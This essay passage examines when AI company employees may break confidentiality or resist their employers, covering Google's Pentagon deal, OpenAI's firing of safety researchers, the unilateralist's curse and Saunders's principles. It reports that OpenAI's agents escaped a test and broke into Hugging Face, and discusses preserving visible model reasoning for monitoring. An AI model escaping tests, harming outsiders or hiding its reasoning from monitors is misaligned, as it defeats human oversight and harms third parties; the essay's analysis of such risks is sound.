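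Turner reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but that losing a few stars would hurt it badly. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop such a deal. Turner also persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, and recruited eight of the eighteen Google DeepMind staff who signed it. He used his vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner never received their assessment.

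News broke on 27 April that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract stated that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner considered this wording non-binding, and Google had no veto over lawful government decisions. Turner resigned without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

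Turner was careful to keep his promises. He did not talk to journalists during the campaign, even off the record, and his essay does not quote private remarks without permission. It leaves out most of his lunch with Dean. It also leaves out most of the petition, because he had told the signers it was not public. He admits that readers cannot check his accounts of private conversations, and that he cut material that would have supported his case.

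This discretion makes Turner's account less convincing on one important point, whether Dean threatened to resign. Turner guesses that he never did, because he thinks a threat would have produced at least some binding terms. But Dean could have made the threat and been refused. Readers know only that Dean publicly supported Anthropic, stayed when Google signed the deal, and left in August to start a company. Turner thinks Dean honoured his pledge by leaving, but acknowledges that no public information connects the departure with the deal.

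The campaign may have delayed the contract. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. The signatures on the court brief had reportedly added to their concerns. The newspaper's sources were unnamed, and Google still signed the contract. Google had also withdrawn from a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Turner cannot have caused that withdrawal, because it happened on 11 February, two weeks before he began campaigning on military contracts.

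The 2018 protest achieved more. Google gave up a contract, and staff pressure also led it to adopt principles that ruled out weapons and some surveillance. But the company removed those prohibitions in February 2025, about seven years later.

In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted colleagues' work and broken its policies, but the organisers said some were only bystanders. Google kept the contract. Before his own campaign, Turner considered sit-ins and strikes but decided that Google's executives had probably learned to withstand them.

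### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, so this is not a clear case of employees knowingly breaking an agreement for a cause.

They had been trying to preserve a way of monitoring AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives people a chance to notice a plan to deceive them. That summer, some AI company staff were discussing new designs in which models would write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni wrote a similar one at OpenAI and shared it with Greenblatt. Balesni says he had removed the company's secrets and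 had permission to discuss the subject with Greenblatt. Greenblatt also worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company fired them.

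OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). On 9 October it added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

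The researchers' accounts are more specific. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without putting anything in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the access itself was not the problem.

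Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said in their letter that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their outside contacts. They also denied being The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything to it.

If nobody kept a copy of the deleted messages, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets. Korbak says that using disappearing messages is a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal, the app the researchers used, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It would be useful to know whether colleagues who used Signal in the same way kept their jobs. If they did, OpenAI needs a better reason for the dismissals, and if it has one, it could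 describe the breach in general terms without revealing the secret.

An earlier dismissal may help explain OpenAI's reluctance to give details. In April 2024 the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, points out that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. The commentator accepts that an employer may also have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private.

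The three probably did not lose their jobs for public criticism alone. Balesni wrote on 10 September that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that it allowed him to say so. OpenAI did not fire either of them then, and there are no reports that it dismissed people simply for signing "Pacing the Frontier". The company more plausibly objected to their dealings with outsiders, whether or not those dealings broke a rule.

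The dismissals seem to have frightened other staff. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. OpenAI says it agrees with what the three recommended in their letter, such as preserving the ability to monitor its models. The three also asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would make it easier to prove a breach and to answer a false accusation.

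On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

### Leaks whose sources stayed hidden

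The same members of Congress cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August. Someone who knew of the warnings presumably told the newspaper, and may have broken a confidentiality agreement by doing so.

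The two employees went to their superiors first, as De George would have asked, and they seem to have been right. On 29 October OpenAI said that its new monitors, tested on a replay of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring could have helped, although engineers who build a monitor after an attack already know what kind of attack to look for.

Leaks like this are hard to count. If a leaker stays anonymous, the public may see a news story but never learn whether its source broke a promise or what happened to them. Suppose 20 employees leak documents and their company identifies and fires 4 of them. Outsiders who hear only about those 4 will conclude that leakers always lose their jobs, when only one in five did. Counting news stories does not solve the problem, because some leaks are never reported and others are reported but change nothing.

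Anonymous leakers can also get other people punished for what they did. If the three researchers are telling the truth about The Information's story, someone else leaked it and set off the inquiry in which they lost their jobs. A leaker who knows that a colleague is innocent should try to clear them, as should the carter whose stable hand took the blame. The leaker could at least tell the company anonymously that the colleague is innocent, though OpenAI might not believe it and may have fired the three for something else.

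### Whether to quit or stay

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether concerned staff should quit. *Do you work at an AI lab?* told them to leave. When a commenter argued that they would do more good by staying, the author suggested a strike. The commenter thought a strike would only get them fired then, but might achieve something in a year or two. The author replied that publicity would protect them and that a year or two might be too late. Another suggestion was a union, though one reader worried that it would put salaries ahead of human survival. "Pacing the Frontier" later showed that more than a thousand staff would act together, although signing a letter is much less risky than striking.

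Turner's experience counts against relying on influence from inside. Hassabis had argued that people who earn Google's trust are included in its decisions and can help settle safety questions when they arise. Turner replied that Hassabis had been included throughout, and Google had still accepted weaker terms than OpenAI's. Turner admitted that Hassabis might have averted something worse. Outsiders can't rule that out, but being included secured no binding terms on autonomous weapons, so it is a weak reason for anyone else to stay. Turner also thought that if employees publicly draw a line and stay after their company crosses it, they teach everyone to ignore their next warning.

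But resigning also gives most employees little power over the company. By Turner's own account, Google can replace an ordinary researcher, so only a star researcher's threat to leave would put much pressure on it. Even several stars would struggle to threaten to leave together. Turner imagines Google offering some of them retention bonuses of $15 million, after which the others would no longer know whom to trust.

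An ordinary researcher who resigns can therefore achieve more by what she says afterwards, as Coxon did. But much of his audience came because he spoke soon after METR's report and was leaving a company that had largely escaped this kind of public rebuke. The next person to resign cannot count on those circumstances, and far fewer people may listen as such resignations become more common.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Because he leads the company's alignment research, his statement probably did more to support Coxon's warning than another resignation would have. Korbak's work is an even better argument for staying. METR needed people inside OpenAI to help it investigate the Hugging Face attack, and someone who had quit in the spring could not have done that. METR's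 report then helped persuade Coxon to resign.

Both men depended on their employers' tolerance, and Korbak lost his employer's. After the dismissals, Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, told staff at AI companies to think carefully about what they worked on. She warned that a company could fire them at any moment and break its promises about how it would use their research. An employee who stays to do good later may never get the chance, and the company keeps everything she has built for it.

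Coxon also criticised a common reason for staying, the belief that a competitor will move faster if one's own company stops. Researchers at every company can say this, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The belief is a much better argument for rules that bind all the companies, which the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for, than for continuing to make models more powerful.

Turner thinks that people who pledged not to support autonomous weapons, and whose employer then sells unrestricted AI to the military, have three honest options. They can explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it, or leave. Similarly, anyone who says she is staying to make AI safer should be able to name work that her replacement would not do, and should decide in advance what would make her leave. Korbak could have pointed to the METR investigation, but a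 capabilities researcher who only hopes to persuade the executives one day has no comparable work to name.

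## Whether the risk of catastrophe from AI is enough

Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic while estimating a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. A researcher who shares his fear may wonder why she should keep her promises to a company that takes such a risk. She can easily conclude that if a carter may take his employer's wagon to free nine people, she may do far more to protect eight billion.

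### Who has compared AI with slavery

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made the comparison directly in *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists* (2025). Elmore imagined an argument in 1858 on the web forum of the effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom work on AI safety. One user protests that having a slaveholder for an uncle doesn't make him a bad person. An abolitionist tells him to say openly that slavery is wrong and to stop contributing to his uncle's business. The user replies that he trained to run a plantation and that the abolitionist movement has no such job for him.

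She was criticizing people who fear AI but cooperate with the companies that build it. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira introduces her as the executive director of PauseAI US and interviews her about safety-minded people who, in her view, have sold out by working at these companies. Her imaginary user also complains, as real people have, that the abolitionist lumps everyone together. Under another forum post, *Influence from within on AI doesn’t work so bye bye*, a commenter who gave money to PauseAI objected to being grouped with people who speed AI up.

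Jesse Gainsburg, who works mostly on animal welfare, replied to Elmore that slavery was real and tangible, whereas nobody can be sure that anyone will build artificial general intelligence. Elmore answered that people who work with the companies on safety say they believe the risk is that important. This is a fair challenge to those people's consistency, but it doesn't show that their belief is true. Another commenter, Ben West, mentioned the New York Manumission Society, which promoted gradual emancipation even though more than half its members owned slaves. Elmore compared its approach to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and thought neither emancipation nor AI safety should depend on the goodwill of the guilty parties.

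Her abolitionist tells the nephew to speak up and withhold his labour, not to take a job on the plantation and wreck the machinery. Even if the comparison is fair, it supports refusing to join an AI company, or leaving one and opposing it, and most defenders of keeping one's word would allow all of that.

Sam Altman had asked whether people would rather give more power to an elected government or to unelected private companies. The post *OpenAI employees* compares this to asking why a private citizen should be free not to spy on his neighbours and report hidden Jews. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must supply whatever an elected government wants. But the citizen has not promised to inform on anyone, so the example doesn't show that an engineer may break a contract he has signed.

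Charles Foster, the Oxford lawyer who defended whistleblowing in breach of contract, mentioned Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German pastor associated with the plot to kill Hitler. Foster thought the right answer was obvious in only a few cases, such as that of the martyrs who refused to worship the emperor, and became unclear as soon as a case differed from these. Fearing an AI catastrophe is quite different from the escape case, and it helps to examine how they differ.

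### The five features compared

The carter knows that the people at the river are slaves, whereas a researcher who fears extinction from AI is making a forecast. She believes that somebody will build a system more capable than people, that it will pursue aims harmful to them, and that nobody will stop it in time. She may have good reasons for each belief, but she cannot confirm them by observation, as the carter can.

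The researcher also cannot point to a particular victim, because the danger is to everyone, including her employer. The people at the river asked for a ride, but nobody has asked her to act for humanity, and people disagree about what they would want from her. A man with an incurable illness might accept some risk from AI in the hope of a treatment, while his healthy neighbour might not. The neighbour can fairly complain that the company is gambling with his life without his consent, but he could make a similar complaint about an employee who secretly gambles on his behalf.

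The difference in timing is less simple. Slavery was already under way, so the carter gained nothing by waiting. The researcher may get better evidence if she waits, but she may also lose her last chance to act. Exposing people to a serious risk can also wrong them before any harm occurs. A passenger may take the keys from a drunk driver without waiting for a crash. But we know roughly how often drunk drivers crash, and nobody has comparable figures for companies that build superintelligence.

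The cases differ more clearly in what lawful remedies are available. A fugitive could not even testify, but an AI researcher can usually report her concern to somebody, though the law does not always protect her. She can also sign a letter, write to her representatives, or resign and campaign, and none of these has to involve breaking a promise.

Finally, the carter frees people by driving them a few miles. If the researcher ruins one training run, her company can start another, and its competitors lose nothing. At most, she can usually change the odds of extinction slightly. All five features make the fear of extinction a weaker reason to break a contract than the carter's, so the argument for acting on it has to rest on the number of lives at stake.

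### Eighty expected lives

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people now alive, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. An employee believes she can cut this risk by one part in a million, perhaps by leaking a document that delays a release. If she is right, her leak would save 80 lives on average, almost nine times the number of people who fled in Van Zandt's wagon, which was nine. If only the expected number of lives saved mattered, she would be justified in breaking almost any contract.

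But the figure of 80 assumes that the leak is sure to help. Suppose it is 55 per cent likely to help and 45 per cent likely to do equal harm. The expected gain is then

0.55 × 80 − 0.45 × 80 = 8

Nine-tenths of the gain is gone, and a small error in her judgement would remove the rest. The table gives the expected number of lives saved for other odds, and for an act that does twice as much harm if it goes wrong as good if it goes right. A minus sign means lives lost.

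| Chance that the act helps | Failure does equal harm | Failure does twice the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 64 | 56 |
| 55 per cent | 8 | −28 |
| 50 per cent | 0 | −40 |
| 45 per cent | −8 | −52 |

Few people could tell whether a leak has a 55 or a 45 per cent chance of making the world safer, but that difference determines whether it saves or loses eight lives on average. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent instead of 1, every figure in the table becomes ten times larger, including the losses. An employee is therefore mistaken to feel more certain that she should act because the danger is great, unless she also has better evidence about what her act will do.

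The carter's plan could fail too, and his passengers might end up worse off if they were recaptured. But he has a fair idea of how likely that is, and they can decide for themselves whether to take the risk.

### How resistance could make things worse

An employee's act may help a less careful rival. Suppose her company would build a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, while the rival's system would have a 2 per cent chance. If her act makes the rival more likely to finish first by one in a million, it adds 0.000001 × 0.01 to the risk of extinction. Across eight billion people, that is 80 expected deaths, which cancels all the benefit she hoped for.

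One commenter on *OpenAI employees* feared this, but another replied that a weaker OpenAI would put less pressure on Google DeepMind, which might then slow down or pause, as Demis Hassabis claims to want. The second commenter also thought that companies further behind were following the leaders and would lack direction without them.

William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams, gives some support to that last point. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay he wrote after resigning, he warns companies not to assume that a close competitor could overtake them, since it may have kept up by copying. If so, delaying the leader could delay everyone. But the employee would need to know how close the rivals are, how much they copy and how careful they would be if they took the lead. Someone who works at only one company will rarely know all this.

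Resistance can also backfire inside the company. Whoever told The Information about OpenAI's Astra model may have wanted to warn people that its thinking was less visible. But the leak set off the inquiry in which three safety researchers who had been trying to prevent that loss of visibility lost their jobs. After a leak, a company may also let fewer people see its test results, leaving fewer to notice a dangerous one. An engineer who sabotages a system she does not fully understand may disable a safeguard.

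None of this proves that resistance usually does harm. An employee who gives a regulator clear evidence of a specific fault can be much more than 55 per cent sure of helping, because somebody can fix the fault. The calculation goes wrong mainly when she expects her act to help through a long chain of effects on the race between companies.

### When a hundred people could each act alone

A careful employee can still misjudge the odds, and she is usually not the only person in a position to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why this matters even if everyone means well. Suppose an act would do harm on balance, and N people could each do it alone. Each has a chance p of wrongly thinking that it would do good, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

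1 − (1 − p)^N

If 100 employees judge independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful action, the chance that at least one of them will take it is 99.4 per cent. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalues the prize.

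The curse is stronger when the question is harder. In Bostrom and colleagues' main example, the true value of the act is −1 and people's errors in judging it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the act beneficial, and with four people the chance that someone acts is about even. If the act were plainly bad, with a value of −3, the chance that someone acts would be about 13 per cent even with 100 people. The curse is therefore a minor worry in the escape case, where few carters would mistake an honest merchant for someone who supplies plantations, but a serious one for employees who must guess how a leak will affect a race between companies.

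One of their historical examples resembles a leak of AI designs. In the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and that all four had kept it secret. Staff at the magazine The Progressive worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy. They meant to serve the public, but a single magazine was able to make the decision for everybody.

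The unilateralist's curse applies to blocking things as well as starting them. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, and an engineer able to ruin a training run has something like a veto over it. Suppose the run would produce a safer model to replace a dangerous one. If 100 engineers could each ruin it, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to, at least one of them will almost certainly stop the safer model from being produced.

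Independence is a strong assumption, since colleagues read the same documents and talk to each other. If their errors were perfectly correlated, they would all be wrong together 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of them is wrong probably lies between 5 and 99.4 per cent, well above what any one of them would expect from her own error rate.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before acting. If they can't, each can require a higher estimated benefit than she would if only she could act. In one of their models, a person who alone could act should do so whenever she estimates a positive benefit, but if four people could act, each should wait for an estimate about as large as the typical error. She can also hold back unless she thinks most of the people able to act would approve.

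### Lone dissenters who were right

That last remedy would have stopped some people whom most of us admire. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, adds Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that loyalty, conformity and fear of punishment already prevent too many people from acting alone, so a further rule in favour of conforming would do more harm than good.

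History is doubtful evidence on whether acting alone does good because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people may remember the lone dissenters who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who failed. They also allow that the unilateralist's curse could be real and still have done more good than harm, if people in the past were generally too obedient. An employee can't learn from either point whether staff at her company are too obedient or too rash.

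Who takes part in the imagined vote matters more. If the carter consulted only other carters in a slave state, they might tell him to stay at home, but the people at the river would vote differently. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the act would affect, and think that doing so might have justified Ellsberg's leak. A commenter on the LessWrong reply added that many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Staff at an AI company likewise have shares and careers that depend on it, and some have promised not to criticise it. The silence of 99 of them is therefore much weaker evidence that the hundredth is mistaken than disagreement from 99 disinterested people who had examined her evidence.

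A wider vote might not support her either. Commenters under *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* quoted a survey of Effective Altruism Forum users. In it, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. About three in five favoured stopping or pausing in some circumstances. These people have thought about AI risk more than most, and may have joined the forum because they were worried. But even those who want a pause may not want a colleague to bring one about by secret sabotage.

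The unilateralist's curse also applies to the companies. Suppose that ten of them could each release a dangerous system, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 89 per cent. An executive who tells his staff not to act alone should be able to explain who has checked his own decision to release a system.

### Letting others check the judgement

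When an employee reports a danger to a competent body, that body can check the employee's judgment before it acts. Suppose again that 100 employees each have a 5 per cent chance of raising the same false alarm, but they raise it with a regulator. If the regulator examines the matter once and has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting the alarm, the chance of a harmful intervention falls from 99.4 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the employees turn to sabotage instead, nobody else examines their reasons before the damage occurs.

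Publication falls between the two, because outsiders can check the evidence and may show it is wrong, but a company cannot recall a published design. A commenter on the LessWrong reply suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". An employee can follow this advice by forming her own view of the danger and arguing for it as hard as she likes, while leaving the decision to shut something down to people who have also heard the other side.

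A large group of American microbiologists managed something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. According to Bostrom and colleagues, they kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming. The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" similarly asked a government to act instead of each deciding alone what to slow down.

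Relying on others is risky because a regulator may dismiss a correct warning. That can strengthen the employee's case for going to the public, but it does not give her a case for sabotage. The regulator may have failed to act because it is incompetent or because she is wrong, and publishing her evidence at least lets others find out which.

An uncertain fear can therefore justify some breaches of contract but not others. An employee with a well-founded fear can be justified in breaking a promise of confidentiality to report it to a regulator, if she discloses only what the regulator needs, because the report does limited harm if she is mistaken. Justifying an act that nobody can correct would take far better evidence.

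### How good the evidence is

Estimates of extinction risk from people inside the industry are high but hard to test, because there is no record of such extinctions to compare them with. Hubinger and Mikita Balesni both gave figures above 10 per cent, and one commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?* gave more than 50. Modest disagreements about each step in the forecast also produce very different answers. If extinction requires three steps, someone who gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, will put the overall risk at 34 per cent, while someone who gives each 30 per cent will put it at under 3.

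Hubinger's estimate deserves some weight because he works in the industry it concerns and so had little to gain by exaggerating. His agreement with Balesni and Jacob Coxon adds less than it seems to, because people in AI safety read much of the same work. As a commenter on the LessWrong reply noted, agreement is more impressive among forecasters who usually disagree. These estimates are still enough to justify taking the danger seriously, and people can insist that companies test their systems properly without first settling whether the risk is 3 per cent or 30.

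Developers also rate the dangers of their own models, but these ratings describe what a model can do, not how likely a catastrophe is. Saunders was at OpenAI while it was drafting its Preparedness Framework, rules for measuring risks such as cyberattacks, persuasion, help with weapons and AI systems acting on their own. A model could get the highest rating, Critical, by creating a biological threat able to kill millions of people, or by doing AI research so independently that it began a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Such a rating is good evidence that a model needs strong safeguards, but it doesn't show whether those safeguards will work.

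According to Saunders, the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a Critical model. When staff raised this, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and others argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing models rated High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment. Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive could overrule the group that advised on safety. Outsiders should be wary of a rating when the same company measures the risk, decides whether its safeguards are good enough and profits from the release.

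The incidents of 2026 are better evidence, because they happened. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed that capable agents could escape from a test and harm outsiders, and that managers under pressure to release a product could fail to act on a warning. Nobody died, however, and an intrusion into a company's computers is far less serious than human extinction.

Saunders ranks kinds of safety evidence, from mathematical proof down to "vibes". He ranks extensive testing that found no danger well above evidence that developers have merely patched a danger they found. He argues that developers who do not understand why a system misbehaved cannot know how many similar problems remain. By that standard, OpenAI's success in flagging a replay of the Hugging Face attack is only modestly reassuring.

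The two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the attack were in a position much closer to the carter's than to that of someone who simply fears extinction. They had seen a specific failure already under way, their managers could have corrected it, and the attack soon produced an identifiable victim. If the executives had kept ignoring them, the employees would have had a strong case for taking their evidence to a regulator, even if they had no view on whether AI will kill everyone. A researcher who thinks it will can usually make a better case by looking for this kind of evidence than by multiplying her estimate of the probability of extinction by the world's population.

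### Odds that could justify anything

Suppose a stranger threatens to kill everyone on earth unless you give him your wallet. If you think there is one chance in a billion that he can do it, and that paying would stop him, then giving him the wallet saves eight lives in expectation. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging, and most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, since anyone could use it to demand anything.

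AI risk differs somewhat from this, because many informed people think the chance of catastrophe is far higher than one in a billion. Mainly, it is a single employee's effect on that chance that is tiny. People reasonably vote, or pay a small tax towards flood defences, although one person's contribution hardly changes the result. If a million people each cut a risk by one part in a million, together they could remove most of it. So an employee should not dismiss an easy and honest act, such as signing a letter, just because its effect is small.

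Relying on expected value alone becomes a problem when the act itself wrongs somebody. On the earlier figures, if killing an innocent person cut the risk by a millionth, it would save 80 expected lives and take one. A threshold deontologist can say that killing is far too grave for so speculative a gain, but someone who only compares expected lives can't. They can say that the killing would probably backfire, which is true, but that seems to be the wrong reason not to do it.

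Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a real example of this worry, an attack whose motive came from the same writing about AI doom that inspired Altman to found OpenAI. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally", along with all violence and intimidation. Belief in enormous stakes had thus led one person to build AI and another to violence. Neither could tell from that belief whether his act would reduce the danger, and each could have calculated that his act was justified.

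### Saunders's case for principles

Saunders thinks people facing such decisions should rely less on calculation and more on principles that would still limit the damage if they turned out to be wrong. He reached this view by imagining himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Scientists had a plausible argument for joining, which was that Hitler might get the bomb first. The US government later had a plausible argument for using it on Japan. Saunders fears he would have accepted the first argument and then been horrified by the result.

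He admires Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the project once it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. Rotblat had changed his mind before. Bostrom and colleagues write that in 1939 he noticed that uranium could sustain a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which helped start the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, so although he was brave and well informed at each stage, he had misjudged the fact his decision depended on.

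Most of Saunders's principles are for people who develop dangerous technology. He says they should seek authority for their decisions from the broadest and most legitimate body they can, and should impose a serious risk on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, he writes, but 10 times might be. He also thinks that a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too great a risk to take for the first atomic test. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Saunders believed that their colleagues' calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. A commenter corrected him, saying that Enrico Fermi and others had kept rechecking until the day of the test.

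If Hubinger's estimate is right, AI companies are running a risk at least a hundred times larger than Saunders's limit. That is a severe criticism of the companies, but the same principles restrict an employee who secretly resists them, because she also imposes a risk on others. If her act would do as much harm when it fails as good when it succeeds, it needs at least a 91 per cent chance of success for its expected benefits to be ten times its expected harms. At 55 per cent, the expected benefits are only 1.2 times the expected harms.

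Saunders leaves open that sabotage may sometimes be justified. He mentions the operations in occupied Norway against the production of heavy water, which Germany could have used for a bomb, and the Stuxnet computer virus, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme. But he would not condone sabotaging AI work today, and he thinks only a government should ever consider it, and only against a reckless developer. This fits his demand for accountability, since nobody appoints or supervises a lone saboteur, and voters cannot remove one as they can a government.

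He thinks the safest default for someone who can no longer uphold her principles at work is to leave. He did so himself, and at first meant to go mostly quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who were staying, but OpenAI's exit agreements changed his mind. He then supported SB 1047, an earlier California bill, partly because it would have protected staff who warned of critical harms even when nobody had broken a law. He wanted insiders to be able to speak to someone with authority, which is different from wanting them to act alone.

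The escape case shows a weakness in Saunders's principles. A carter who sought approval from the lawful authorities in 1850 would have had to return his passengers. Saunders could reply that an authority is neither broad nor legitimate if it excludes the people whose freedom is at stake, and that seems right. But the carter would have had to see this for himself while judges, Congress and many of his neighbours told him otherwise.

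### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn as an example of someone who could not see it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy from Missouri who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. He asks himself what poor Miss Watson, Jim's owner, ever did to him that he should let her property go. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two slave hunters ask about the man on his raft, he tells them the man is white.

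Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's arguments are for betraying Jim. Huck has learned to feel bound to a slaveholder who has done him no harm. On the other side he has only a feeling for his friend, and he thinks himself weak for giving way to it. When Jim calls Huck the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him, Huck feels sick but doesn't count the promise as a reason to protect him. Bennett suspects that in Huck's morality promises to slaves don't count at all.

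An employee may similarly feel guilty about breaking a non-disclosure agreement because her workplace has taught her to take the company's claims more seriously than those of anyone outside it. Her guilt is worth examining, but it does not prove that the agreement binds her. According to *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020), Bennett thought people should check their principles against their sympathies, though he did not think sympathy should always win.

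Bennett's other main example is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps and told his physician that greatness had to step over dead bodies to create new life. Bennett argues that Himmler felt some sympathy for his victims and took pride in overcoming it for the sake of his principles. An AI employee considering a leak is nothing like Himmler, but if a plan to save humanity requires her to frame a colleague or endanger a user, her reluctance to hurt that person is a good reason to doubt the plan.

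But sympathy is a poor guide to the risk itself. Huck could hear Jim's voice across the water, whereas the possible victims of an AI catastrophe are billions of strangers, some not yet born. An employee will more easily sympathize with the manager who hired her and the colleagues who would lose their jobs, and that sympathy could keep her silent about a danger she ought to report.

Clarke doubts that Huck's sympathies were reliable even towards Jim. When Jim talks of freeing his own children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them. After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. Later he helps Tom Sawyer turn Jim's rescue into a game. They fill Jim's cabin with rats and snakes and hide metal in his food, and Huck shows no concern when the metal damages Jim's teeth. Clarke concludes that Huck needed to think more consciously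 about his morals, because the sympathies that Bennett trusted were formed in a slave society.

Clarke's criticism is persuasive, and it applies as much to an employee who acts on a strong feeling that her company is evil as to one who feels she must be loyal. Huck kept his struggle to himself and never asked Jim what he thought. An employee can put her evidence and her plan to a lawyer, or to a colleague who thinks she is wrong, while she still has time to change her mind.
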